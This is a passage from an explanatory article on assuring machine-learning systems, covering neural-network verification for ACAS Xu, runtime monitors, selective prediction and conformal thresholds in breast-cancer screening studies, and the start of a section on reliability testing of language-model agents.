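Suppose the property to prove is that *y* never exceeds 1 when *x* lies between −1 and 1. The search is then for an *x* in that range with *y* > 1. Each hidden unit can output anything from 0 to 1, so on these ranges alone *y* might be as high as 2, and the question stays open. Splitting on the first unit settles it:

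- **First unit active.** Then *x* ≥ 0, so −*x* is not positive and *h*<sub>2</sub> = 0. This gives *y* = *x*, which is at most 1.
- **First unit inactive.** Then *x* ≤ 0, so *h*<sub>1</sub> = 0 and *h*<sub>2</sub> = −*x*. This gives *y* = −*x*, which is again at most 1.

Neither case allows a violation, so the property is proved. There were four combinations of states, but one split was enough because each choice for the first unit also settled the second. If the limit were 0.8 instead of 1, the active case would allow *x* = 0.9, and anyone could confirm this counterexample by running the network. (Katz and colleagues use the same equations as their running example. They describe the output as equal to *x*, but it is the absolute value of *x*.)

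The ten properties gave 171 property-network pairs to check. Reluplex proved 130, found counterexamples to 36 and timed out on 5. It proved the head-on property for all 42 applicable networks in a total of about eight hours. Thirty-five of the counterexamples violated the same property, which requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. The researchers later judged these violations acceptable because the networks are built to favour repeating the previous advisory. The last counterexample revealed a real discrepancy between a network and the original table, which the researchers planned to correct by retraining.

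Verifiers have become much faster since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 of the competition's ACAS Xu queries, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, under a limit of 116 seconds per query. Reluplex had needed an average of 2.7 hours per network to prove one of the same properties.

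### What the proofs leave out

The usefulness of a proof depends on the property it establishes. The head-on property covers aircraft that are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn moves an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. The property is a reasonable check for absurd advice, but an aircraft following a network that satisfies it could still collide in every head-on encounter.

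Showing that the system avoids collisions requires analysing the whole loop, in which the network gives an advisory, the aircraft moves, and the network runs again. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this by working backwards. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, which leaves a finite number of inputs to check. They began with every state in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude, and found which states one second earlier could have led there under the networks' advisories. They repeated this step until either no earlier states remained or they reached a state with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system starts to operate. In the second case, they had found a complete path from a normal start to a near-collision.

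Bak and Tran found collisions even though they assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. Some of the collisions occurred in the original system without rounding. They could prove the rounded system safe with tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, so its safety depends on a narrower operating envelope than the designers intended. Both results are about an early prototype, but they show that a system can be unsafe even when many proofs about its single advisories are correct.

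The proofs also start from the numbers that reach the network. If a sensor reports an intruder at 5,000 feet when it is really at 1,700, the head-on property does not apply. ACAS Xu allows for sensor error by turning its readings into several possible states, each with a weight, and choosing the advisory with the best weighted score. This is a sensible use of uncertainty, but it can undo a proof about individual states. Suppose the intruder is equally likely to be in either of two positions:

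| | Clear of conflict | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in position 1 | 2 | **1** | 10 |
| Score in position 2 | 2 | 10 | **1** |
| Average | **2** | 5.5 | 5.5 |

In this example, which uses invented scores, "clear of conflict" is not the best advisory in either position, so the property holds in both. However, that advisory has the best average score. A proof would have to cover the averaging step to rule this out.

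Verification can also miss errors caused by rounding, because verifiers usually assume exact real arithmetic while computers round after each calculation. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used this mismatch to attack image classifiers. They dimmed an image until the verifier could only just certify that no permitted change would alter its label. They then took the permitted change that came closest to altering the label and added tiny random adjustments until rounding error made the network misclassify the image, which the verifier had certified was impossible. Different processors and software libraries round differently, so each needed its own attack images.

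These failures occur very close to the boundary between two answers, where a random disturbance would rarely land but an attacker can aim. Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers allow for the worst possible rounding error, or that engineers use networks with whole-number arithmetic.

Verifiers can have ordinary bugs too. Ladner and colleagues penalized eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. The fourth-placed tool had 94 such penalties and the winner had one. The organizers hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

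### Small changes to images and text

For ACAS Xu, engineers can write the right answer as a formula because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds, but nobody has such a formula for "this image contains a pedestrian". Researchers therefore often verify local robustness, which Rueß and Burton call local resilience. A network is locally robust if its answer stays the same for every input within a distance *δ* of a known example. Katz and colleagues measure that distance by the largest change to any single input value. At one ACAS Xu input, Reluplex found a counterexample for *δ* = 0.05 and proved that none exists for *δ* = 0.025. Local robustness guarantees only that the answer is stable, so a network that mislabels the known example can still satisfy it by giving the same wrong answer for every nearby input.

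In Ladner and colleagues' results, the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties posed for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of these allowed only one pixel to change. But it proved 123 of 200 properties, within 100 seconds each, for two much smaller vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with language models. The transformers had only two or three layers, and the permitted change was 1/255 of the brightness range. The type of network and the size of the permitted change therefore matter at least as much as the number of parameters.

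Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. It may have found a better method, but the benchmark can't confirm this. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly every image with a known counterexample, so false reports of proofs would go unnoticed. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

Making a network provably robust also lowers its accuracy. One classifier in the competition, trained to make verification easier, labelled 57% of a standard set of small test images correctly. Its certified accuracy, the share of images that it labelled correctly and for which a verifier could prove robustness to changes of 8/255, was 35%.

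Randomized smoothing works for networks of any size, because it only runs the network and never analyses its interior. It adds random noise to many copies of the input and returns the label that the network gives most often. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, and the network gives label A to a share *p* of the noisy copies, where *p* is more than half. How far could an attacker move the input before A lost its majority? Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the answer in 2019, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

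1. The attacker moves the input a straight-line distance *r*, and the cloud of noisy copies moves with it.
2. A's share falls fastest if the boundary of the region labelled A is flat and at right angles to the move. In this worst case, only positions along the line of the move matter.
3. A share *p* of the original cloud lies on A's side, so the boundary is *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*) from the cloud's centre. Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve below which a share *p* of it lies.
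4. After the move, the boundary is *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r* from the centre. A keeps its majority while this is positive.

The answer is therefore safe against any move shorter than

*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*).

For *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so *R* is about 0.64. On an image with pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker could change one value by almost 0.64 without changing the answer. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a standard colour image, the same distance allows each value to change by less than half a brightness step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

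In practice *p* has to be estimated, so the guarantee is statistical. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all get label A, they support only *p* ≥ 0.993 at 99.9% confidence, which gives *R* ≈ 1.23 for the same *σ*. Each answer also requires running the network 1,000 times. More noise raises *σ* but usually lowers *p*, because it degrades the image.

Both approaches need a measure of distance between inputs that reflects differences in meaning. Differences in pixel values work for images, at least for small changes, because shifting every pixel's brightness by 1/255 leaves a picture that looks the same to a person. Text has no agreed equivalent, because inserting "not" into a maintenance note reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can replace every word and preserve it.

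Researchers worked around this in safeNLP, the competition's text benchmark. They took sentences such as medical questions to a chatbot, produced variants with typing errors, changed words and paraphrases, and used a language model to turn each variant into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around the variants of each sentence and asked whether a small classifier gave every point in the box the same label. The best tools settled all 1,080 cases, proving that it did in 418 and did not in 662.

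These proofs cover a classifier with 128 hidden units, not the language model that produced the numbers. Some points in the box may not correspond to any real sentence, so some of the refutations may be harmless. A new paraphrase may also fall outside the box, and an attacker who knows how the designers drew the box can look for one.

### A simple controller that can override a complex one

When engineers can't prove enough about a network, they can pair it with a runtime monitor and a simpler, verified controller, as in the design that Rueß and Burton describe. This is called runtime assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. At each step, the monitor calculates where the network's next command could take the machine. It allows the command only if the simple controller could still keep the machine safe from there.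 Otherwise, the simple controller takes over. The machine therefore stays in states from which the simple controller can protect it, whatever the network does.

A monitor that overrides the network needs a safety condition it can compute from its readings and a safe action that works in the time available. Suppose two aircraft are flying directly at each other, each at 600 feet per second, and the fallback is a turn at 3 degrees per second. The turning aircraft needs nearly six seconds to move 500 feet sideways, during which the gap closes by almost 7,000 feet. The monitor therefore has to switch to the fallback while the aircraft are at least that far apart, plus 1,200 feet for every second of delay in sensing or response. At the 1,800 feet of the head-on property, it is too late to turn safely. But a monitor that switches much too early will override the network so often that the network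 is of little use.

The guarantee also depends on the assumptions behind the safety condition, which in this example are that the intruder keeps flying straight and the readings are correct. The action must be safe when it is needed. For the robotaxis in San Francisco, stopping was not always safe.

### From a safety target to a detection rate

Engineers also have to decide how accurate a learned component must be. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works this out for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A neural network looks for the sign in images from a forward-facing camera. The calculation starts from the consequences of failure and works down:

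1. Pilots already watch for these signs, so the safety assessment rates a failed warning as minor. Aviation guidance allows a minor failure at most once per 1,000 flight hours on average.
2. A fault tree, which shows how component failures combine into a system failure, gives missed signs a budget of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, on the assumption that a flight involves two signs on average.
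3. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more.
4. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability *p*, independently of the other images, the probability of failure is

P(failure) = Σ<sub>*i*=7…12</sub> C(12, *i*) *p*<sup>*i*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>12−*i*</sup>,

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. This reaches the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

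On this calculation, a network that misses the sign in one image in ten can be part of a system that misses one sign in 20,000. But the improvement comes entirely from assuming that the misses are independent, which is false here. The system must detect a sign from up to 85 metres away. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, a pilot who takes three seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 66 metres to stop, which leaves the camera little more than a second to detect the sign. Twelve images taken in a second are nearly identical, so if low sun hides the sign in one of them, it probably hides it in all of them.

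In the extreme case, the network detects a sign in all 12 images or in none. It could then meet the 0.1 requirement exactly and still miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the system target. Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated and argues that the formula is acceptable for setting requirements but not for verifying them. This is defensible only because Pai also keeps the system target as a separate requirement, to be checked on realistic sequences. The per-image figure is useful to the people training the network, but meeting it does not show that the system is safe.

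Independence also affects how much test data is needed. Pai calculates that confirming the network's error rate to within 0.012 takes at least 26,393 independent images, and hundreds of video frames of one sign add little more information than a single image. That calculation is for a minor failure, whereas the target for failures that could destroy an aircraft is closer to one failure per billion flight hours. Regulators are still working out how to approve any learned component.

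### Proofs for the software around a language model

None of these methods can yet prove that a large language model is safe. Transformers with only two or three layers are still hard to verify, and no formula defines a correct answer to an arbitrary question. But the code around the model that reads its output, checks permissions, runs the monitor and switches to the fallback is ordinary software, and engineers can specify exactly what much of it must do.

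Such proofs used to take too much work for most projects. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. Language models are reducing that work because they can write much of the proof. As Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025), they don't have to be reliable, because the proof checker, a small program that is itself verified, will reject invalid proofs until the model produces a valid one.

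Kleppmann expects verification to become practical for much more software as proofs become easier to produce, and would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code. But a proof checker can't determine whether a property is the one that matters, so people still have to choose it well, as with the head-on property for ACAS Xu.

For the grid adviser, engineers could require the model to propose each switching action in a fixed format, and have a conventional program calculate whether the action would overload any line. They could then prove that no command reaches a breaker unless it has passed this check. The proof would hold for every possible output of the model, including one an attacker caused through a maintenance note. It would not show that the action was a good one, or protect the operator from bad advice the model gave in prose.

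## Breast-screening AI that leaves uncertain cases to radiologists

No formula defines what a cancer looks like on an X-ray, so engineers can't prove that a breast-screening network gives the right answer. They can instead let it judge only the scans for which its confidence is high and leave the rest to radiologists, an approach called selective prediction. Researchers have tested forms of it on scans from hundreds of thousands of women.

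### When to hand a case over

A selective system answers fewer cases when its confidence threshold is stricter. If its confidence score distinguishes correct answers from errors well, the error rate among the answered cases also falls. Designers can plot that error rate against the share of cases answered. If the score cannot distinguish correct answers from errors at all, the curve is flat, because the error rate stays the same however many cases the system answers.

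*AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* gives some real points on such a curve. An AI system scored the scans of 99,489 women in Norway from 1 (lowest risk) to 10, and radiologists had found cancer in 688 of the women. The table shows what would have happened if nobody had read the lowest-risk scans.

| Scans left unread | Share of all scans | Cancers among them | Cancer rate among them | Cancer rate among scans added at this step |
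|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 1–5 | 55.4% | 15 | 1 in 3,677 | 1 in 3,677 |
| Scores 1–7 | 70.8% | 21 | 1 in 3,355 | 1 in 2,550 |
| Scores 1–7, plus 8–9 in the two densest breast categories | 77.0% | 33 | 1 in 2,322 | 1 in 514 |

Where on the curve should a designer stop? The engineer C. K. Chow gave the standard answer in 1970, which is to hand a case over whenever answering has the higher expected cost. Suppose a wrong answer costs *E*, handing over costs *H*, and the system is right with probability *p*. Answering then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*E*, so the system should hand over when

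(1 − *p*)*E* > *H*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *H*/*E*.

If an error costs 20 times as much as a handover, the threshold is 95%.

The system should clear a scan when *qM* < *r*, where *q* is the probability that the scan contains a cancer the radiologists would have found, *M* is the harm of missing that cancer, and *r* is the burden of reading the scan. Suppose a health service judges that one missed cancer is as bad as 1,500 unnecessary readings (an invented figure). The system should then clear scans whose risk is below 1 in 1,500. Extending the cleared group from scores 1–5 to 1–7 meets this threshold, because the added scans contain one cancer per 2,550 scans. Scans with scores of 8 and 9 should still go to radiologists, because they contain one cancer per 514 scans, even though adding them would leave the average for the whole cleared group below the threshold, at one in 2,322.

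Chow's rule requires calibrated probabilities. A score from 1 to 10 is not a probability, so designers have to use past scans to measure how often cancer was present at each score. The rule also uses a fixed penalty for handing a case to a person, but that penalty should rise when many cases arrive at once and the people reviewing them run short of time, as Waymo's remote staff did in the San Francisco blackout.

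### How the PRAIM study divided the work

Selective prediction can make an AI and a radiologist more accurate together than either is alone. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* describes a retrospective German study in which AI alone found 84.6% of cancers and correctly cleared 91.3% of healthy women. The average unaided radiologist did better on both measures, with 87.2% and 93.4%. When the AI decided only the cases on which it was confident and referred the rest to a radiologist, the figures rose to 89.8% and 94.4%. This is possible because the AI made most of its mistakes on cases it would have referred.

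*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a study that tested the approach in Germany's national screening programme for women aged 50–69. The study included 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each woman's images independently. If either found something suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall her for further tests.

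The AI system, made by Vara, uses two models with separate thresholds. One is set to miss as few cancers as possible. It tagged 56.7% of scans as normal, and radiologists could see the tag in their worklist before they read the scan. The other is set to raise few false alarms, and it picked out the 1.5% of scans it scored as most suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these scans unsuspicious, the software then displayed an alert, called the safety net, that marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The delay makes radiologists form their own view first. The remaining 42% of scans got no label.

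Radiologists still read every scan, so the AI only gave advice. That advice affected their reading times, which had a median of 16 seconds for scans tagged normal, 30 seconds for unlabelled scans and 99 seconds for safety-net scans.

PRAIM was an observational study in which the 119 radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software. A scan counted towards the AI group if at least one of its two readers used it. Some radiologists read the normal-tagged scans with the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because that program had better tools for examining suspicious images. As a result, 59.4% of scans in the AI group had a normal tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group. When the researchers learned of this, they changed their analysis plan and weighted the data so that the two groups matched in readers and share of normal tags.

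| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubled the difference in cancers found and reversed the difference in recalls. The surplus of easy scans can't explain the change in recalls, because easy scans lead to fewer recalls. The change must come mostly from differences between the radiologists who used the AI often and those who rarely did. The headline result, a 17.6% higher detection rate (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), therefore depends heavily on the statistical model. When Eisemann and colleagues tested the model by replacing the AI with a placebo intervention, the difference fell to 0.8%. That is reassuring, although the margin of error was about ten percentage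 points either way. Vara employed some of the study's authors.

More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond a milk duct. The AI group had 1.4 cases of DCIS per 1,000 women and the control group had 0.8. Some cases of DCIS would never have harmed the woman, so finding them can lead to needless treatment. The difference in invasive cancers, 5.2 against 4.8 per 1,000 women, could be due to chance.

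The safety net seems to account for most of the gain. In the AI group, 3,959 scans scored high enough to trigger it. Radiologists had already marked many of these as suspicious, so the alert appeared for 2,233. They changed their assessment for 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. That is 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0. Each scan also had a second reader, who might have caught some of these cancers, although Eisemann and colleagues write that they would have been missed without the safety net. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were for cancers.

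The normal tags were rarely wrong by the study's count. Radiologists in the AI group still sent 8,032 scans tagged normal to a consensus conference and recalled 1,905 of the women, 20 of whom had cancer. That is about 95 recalls for each cancer, compared with about 7 in the AI group as a whole.

### Cancers that nobody found

The 20 cancers include only those that radiologists found despite the tag. PRAIM followed women for at least 200 days, which was long enough to record a diagnosis after a recall but too short to count most interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening round. If the AI and both radiologists missed a cancer, the study counted the woman as healthy.

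In another Norwegian study, *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, the AI scored 54% of scans from 1 to 5, close to the share tagged as normal in PRAIM. Those scans accounted for 1.6% of the cancers found at screening but 24.3% of the interval cancers.

This finding can be applied to PRAIM for a rough estimate. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) cites a detection rate of about 70–72% for the German programme in 2011–2016. At 71%, the 2,881 cancers found in PRAIM's two groups would imply almost 1,200 missed cancers. If 24.3% of those had been tagged normal, the number of cancers tagged normal would rise from 45 to about 330, or from 1.6% to about 8% of all cancers. These figures indicate only the scale, because the two AI systems differ and the Norwegian sample contained unusually many cancers.

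Longer follow-up lowers every reader's measured sensitivity, the share of cancers the reader finds. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's AI on past scans of 115,973 women in the UK's National Health Service. Its sensitivity was 91% when they counted only cancers found at that screening, but 54% when they added cancers found over the next 39 months. The first human reader found 44% of the cancers in the longer count.

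Interval cancers that the AI scored as low risk are not by themselves a reason against leaving scans unread. Chow's rule compares the AI with the radiologists who would otherwise read the scans, and the radiologists missed these cancers too. Many were probably not visible on the images. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, an AI scored 19 of 46 interval cancers as low risk, and radiologists who looked back at the images classed 12 of the 19 as true negatives.

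But a normal tag could cause a miss if it makes radiologists look less carefully. The PRAIM results hint at this. PRAIM's software also scored the control group's scans, but the radiologists used their ordinary program and did not see the scores. They found cancer in 25 of 107,164 scans tagged normal, or about one in 4,300. In the AI group, where at least one reader used the AI software, the rate was about one in 7,700. This is weak evidence because the numbers are small and the readers differed. Follow-up should show whether the AI group has more interval cancers among its normal-tagged scans.

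### Leaving low-risk scans unread

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the normal-tagged scans. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and the recall rate would have been 15.0% lower.

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, reports a Spanish trial of a similar arrangement with 31,301 women. Each woman's scan went through standard double reading and, in parallel, a process in which the AI cleared scans it classed as low risk and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The AI-supported process cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised the detection rate from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000.

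It also raised the recall rate by 14.8%, from 4.8% to 5.5% according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The trial could not show that recall was "noninferior", meaning no worse than standard reading by more than an agreed margin. Allegretto reports that it was noninferior, which contradicts the trial's abstract. For every 1,000 women, the AI process therefore found one more cancer and recalled seven more women, six of whom did not have cancer.

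Recall rose in Spain, although the German calculation had predicted a fall. One possible reason is that clearing low-risk scans prevents some false alarms, while AI support on the remaining scans creates others. PRAIM limited these extra false alarms by holding back its alert until the radiologist had reached a view. The Spanish increases in recall and detection came from ordinary digital mammography. Both rates were stable in tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture of the breast.

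The strongest evidence about interval cancers comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The AI sent higher-risk scans to two radiologists and the rest to one, and marked suspicious areas for them, so it never cleared a scan alone. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, AI-supported screening cut the reading workload by 44% and found 29% more cancers.

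Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results after two years of follow-up:

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

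There were 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without. The ratio of the rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the upper limit of 1.18 narrowly does so. The trial did not show a decrease, since chance could easily produce a difference of this size, although Lund University reported "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline.

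Those counts and the sensitivity figures imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI support and 262 without. The AI-supported group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer in the following two years. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have turned up at the next screening round, and some might never have caused harm. A higher sensitivity figure is consistent with both possibilities.

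A screening service that cuts its reading staff because of such results still needs people to read the scans that the AI doesn't. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a study at NHS Grampian in Scotland, an old coding error stopped 29.1% of scans from reaching the AI. The AI did not read 10.4% of the scans it did receive because they met its exclusion criteria. In November 2026 England launched a larger trial of AI in screening, due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

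### A cut-off that stopped working

After the test on past scans, Kelly and colleagues connected Google's AI to two London screening services, covering 12 sites, in the winter of 2023–24. The AI scored 9,266 new cases without affecting anyone's care. The team had set each service's threshold for recommending a recall on historical scans from 2016. After about two weeks, they compared the AI with the first human reader:

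| Recall rate | AI, service 1 | First reader, service 1 | AI, service 2 | First reader, service 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold from 2016 data | 11.3% | 3.8% | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% | 10% | 4.7% |

With the original threshold, the AI would have recalled two to three times as many women as the radiologist. But it distinguished cancers from healthy cases as well as before. Its AUC (area under the curve) was 0.98 on both the old and the new scans. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy case.

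The AUC can stay the same because it depends only on the order of the scores, while the decisions made at a fixed threshold depend on their values. Suppose three healthy scans score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, a cancer scores 0.8, and the threshold is 0.6. The system flags only the cancer. Now suppose a new X-ray machine produces sharper images that raise every score by 0.2. The cancer still ranks first, so the AUC is still perfect, but the third healthy scan now scores 0.7 and the system flags it too. Raising the threshold to 0.8 restores the original decisions without changing the model.

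Newer machines probably contributed to the shift. In the 2016-era data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. The radiologists had also become more selective since then, and the mix of women differed.

A single new threshold works well only if the shift affects all scans alike. If a service has both kinds of machine, a healthy scan from the newer one may score higher than a scan showing cancer from the older one. The ranking then gets worse, and the service needs either a retrained model or a separate threshold for each machine.

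Kelly and colleagues recalibrated the AI by choosing new thresholds based on the first two weeks of scores, leaving the network unchanged. They did not yet know which women had cancer, so they used the recall rate as a substitute. They aimed for an AI recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. They also aimed to keep predicted arbitrations, in which further readers settle disagreements, below 2.5 times the usual number. Service 1 then met the recall target exactly, but Service 2 missed it by more than three percentage points. Both services' figures varied widely from week to week.

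The recall rate is available quickly, but it can mislead. If it rises because more of the women have cancer, a stricter threshold will miss some of those cancers. A shift that raises scores is also easier to notice than one that lowers them, because extra recalls show up within days. If scores had fallen instead, the AI would have cleared more women, the radiologists' workload would have looked better than expected, and some of the missed cancers would have appeared only over the following three years. A service should therefore investigate an unexpected fall in AI recalls as seriously as a rise.

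Software updates can shift scores too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of one product on the same kind of screening data. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, and the older one to 87.1%. A threshold chosen for one version may therefore be wrong for the next. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a companion to the NHS study, the developer used 10,000 local cases from each screening centre to set its threshold, and said it would do the same before any clinical use.

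### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method for choosing a threshold that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Instead of always giving one answer, the system gives a set of possible answers, and the designer decides in advance how often the set must contain the right one. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a target of 90%:

1. Set aside some cases with known answers that the model did not learn from. Suppose there are 99.
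2. For each case, calculate an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A confident right answer scores near 0 and a confident wrong one near 1.
3. Sort the scores and find the one in position (*n* + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, where *n* is the number of cases. For 99 cases, this is the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. For a new case, calculate the error score that each possible answer would have if it were correct, and keep every answer that scores 0.70 or less. In other words, keep every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.30.

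A selective system can then act on sets with one answer and hand over the others:

| New scan | Probability of cancer | Probability of normal | Answers kept | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.96 | Normal | Clear |
| B | 0.42 | 0.58 | Both | Hand to a radiologist |
| C | 0.81 | 0.19 | Cancer | Recall |

With the new case's true error score added to the 99 others, there are 100 scores. If the new case is of the same kind as the old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (lowest) to 100. The set contains the right answer whenever that rank is 90 or below, so the probability is 90/100. Ties between scores can only raise this probability. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but a poor model produces more sets with two answers, and so more work for radiologists.

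The 90% applies to all the sets together, not to the cases that the system decides alone. A set with both answers always includes the correct one. If half of the sets contain both, all the errors fall in the other half, and the system is wrong on 20% of the cases it decides. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration samples. With 99 calibration cases, the true rate for a particular threshold typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

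The proof requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases would not change the probability of seeing those data. Random draws from one population meet this condition, but scans from 2016 and 2023 do not if the machines have changed, so a conformal threshold set on the older scans could have failed as Google's did. Recalibrating on recent scans would restore the guarantee, but it requires the correct diagnosis for each scan. It can take three years to learn that a cleared woman was healthy, whereas Kelly and colleagues could measure recall rates after two weeks.

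### Subgroups hidden by the average

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee applies only to the average across all women. If 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, a system that labels every scan normal is right for 99.4% of women, far above the 90% target, but misses every cancer.

Designers can fix this problem by calibrating on cancers alone. If they have 99 known cancers and set the threshold at the 90th smallest error score, at least 90% of future cancers will, on average, keep the label "cancer", so the system will clear no more than 10% of them. But the same problem can recur among types of cancer. Lehnen and colleagues ran an AI system alongside two radiologists for 15,356 German women. The AI flagged a case only if it gave the top score of 10. It flagged 102 of the 115 cancers that the programme found (89%), but only 8 of the 12 that were triple-negative, an aggressive type (67%).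 The average radiologist found about 10 of those 12.

With only 12 cases, the AI's true rate for triple-negative cancers could be anywhere from 35% to 90%. A conformal threshold for this type would reflect that uncertainty by being loose. The formula gives position 13 × 0.9 = 11.7, which rounds up to 12, so the threshold would have to include even the lowest-scored of the 12 cancers, which the AI gave 2 out of 10. The system would then refer every scan scoring 2 or more, which would save little work. In *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, an early test of a similar ten-point score on a sample with many cancers, leaving scores of 1 and 2 unread reduced the reading by only 17%.

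More cases of the rare type would allow a more useful threshold, but collecting them takes a long time. Kelly and colleagues estimate that confirming equal performance in one subgroup takes 150–200 cancers found at screening, or roughly 10,000–15,000 examinations. Among the 115,973 women in their test on past scans, only 21 in the mixed-ethnicity group had cancer.

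## Language-model agents under injected faults

A language-model agent carries out a series of actions, unlike a breast-screening AI, which produces one score per scan. Software called a scaffold gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web search or a booking database. The scaffold runs whichever tool the model requests and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next step. A task may take dozens of steps, and a tool can fail at any of them.

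In fault injection, engineers cause faults on purpose and observe how the system responds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

### Four dimensions of reliability

The researchers, at Princeton University, looked for ideas of reliability that recur in aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control. They settled on four dimensions and twelve measures:

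| Dimension | What it covers | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task go the same way | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, cost |
| Robustness | How much accuracy the agent keeps when conditions change | Tool faults, altered tool formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence is informative | Calibration, discrimination, and a score combining both |
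| Safety | How often the agent breaks its rules, and how badly | Compliance, severity of harm |

Their overall reliability score is the average of the first three. They report safety separately because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1%.

For outcome consistency, let *p̂* be the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. The task scores (2*p̂* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, and close to 0 if they split evenly. Suppose two agents each attempt five tasks five times:

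| | Successes on each task | Accuracy | Score for each task | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5, 5, 5, 0, 0 | 60% | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 |
| Agent B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 60% | 0.04 each | 0.04 |

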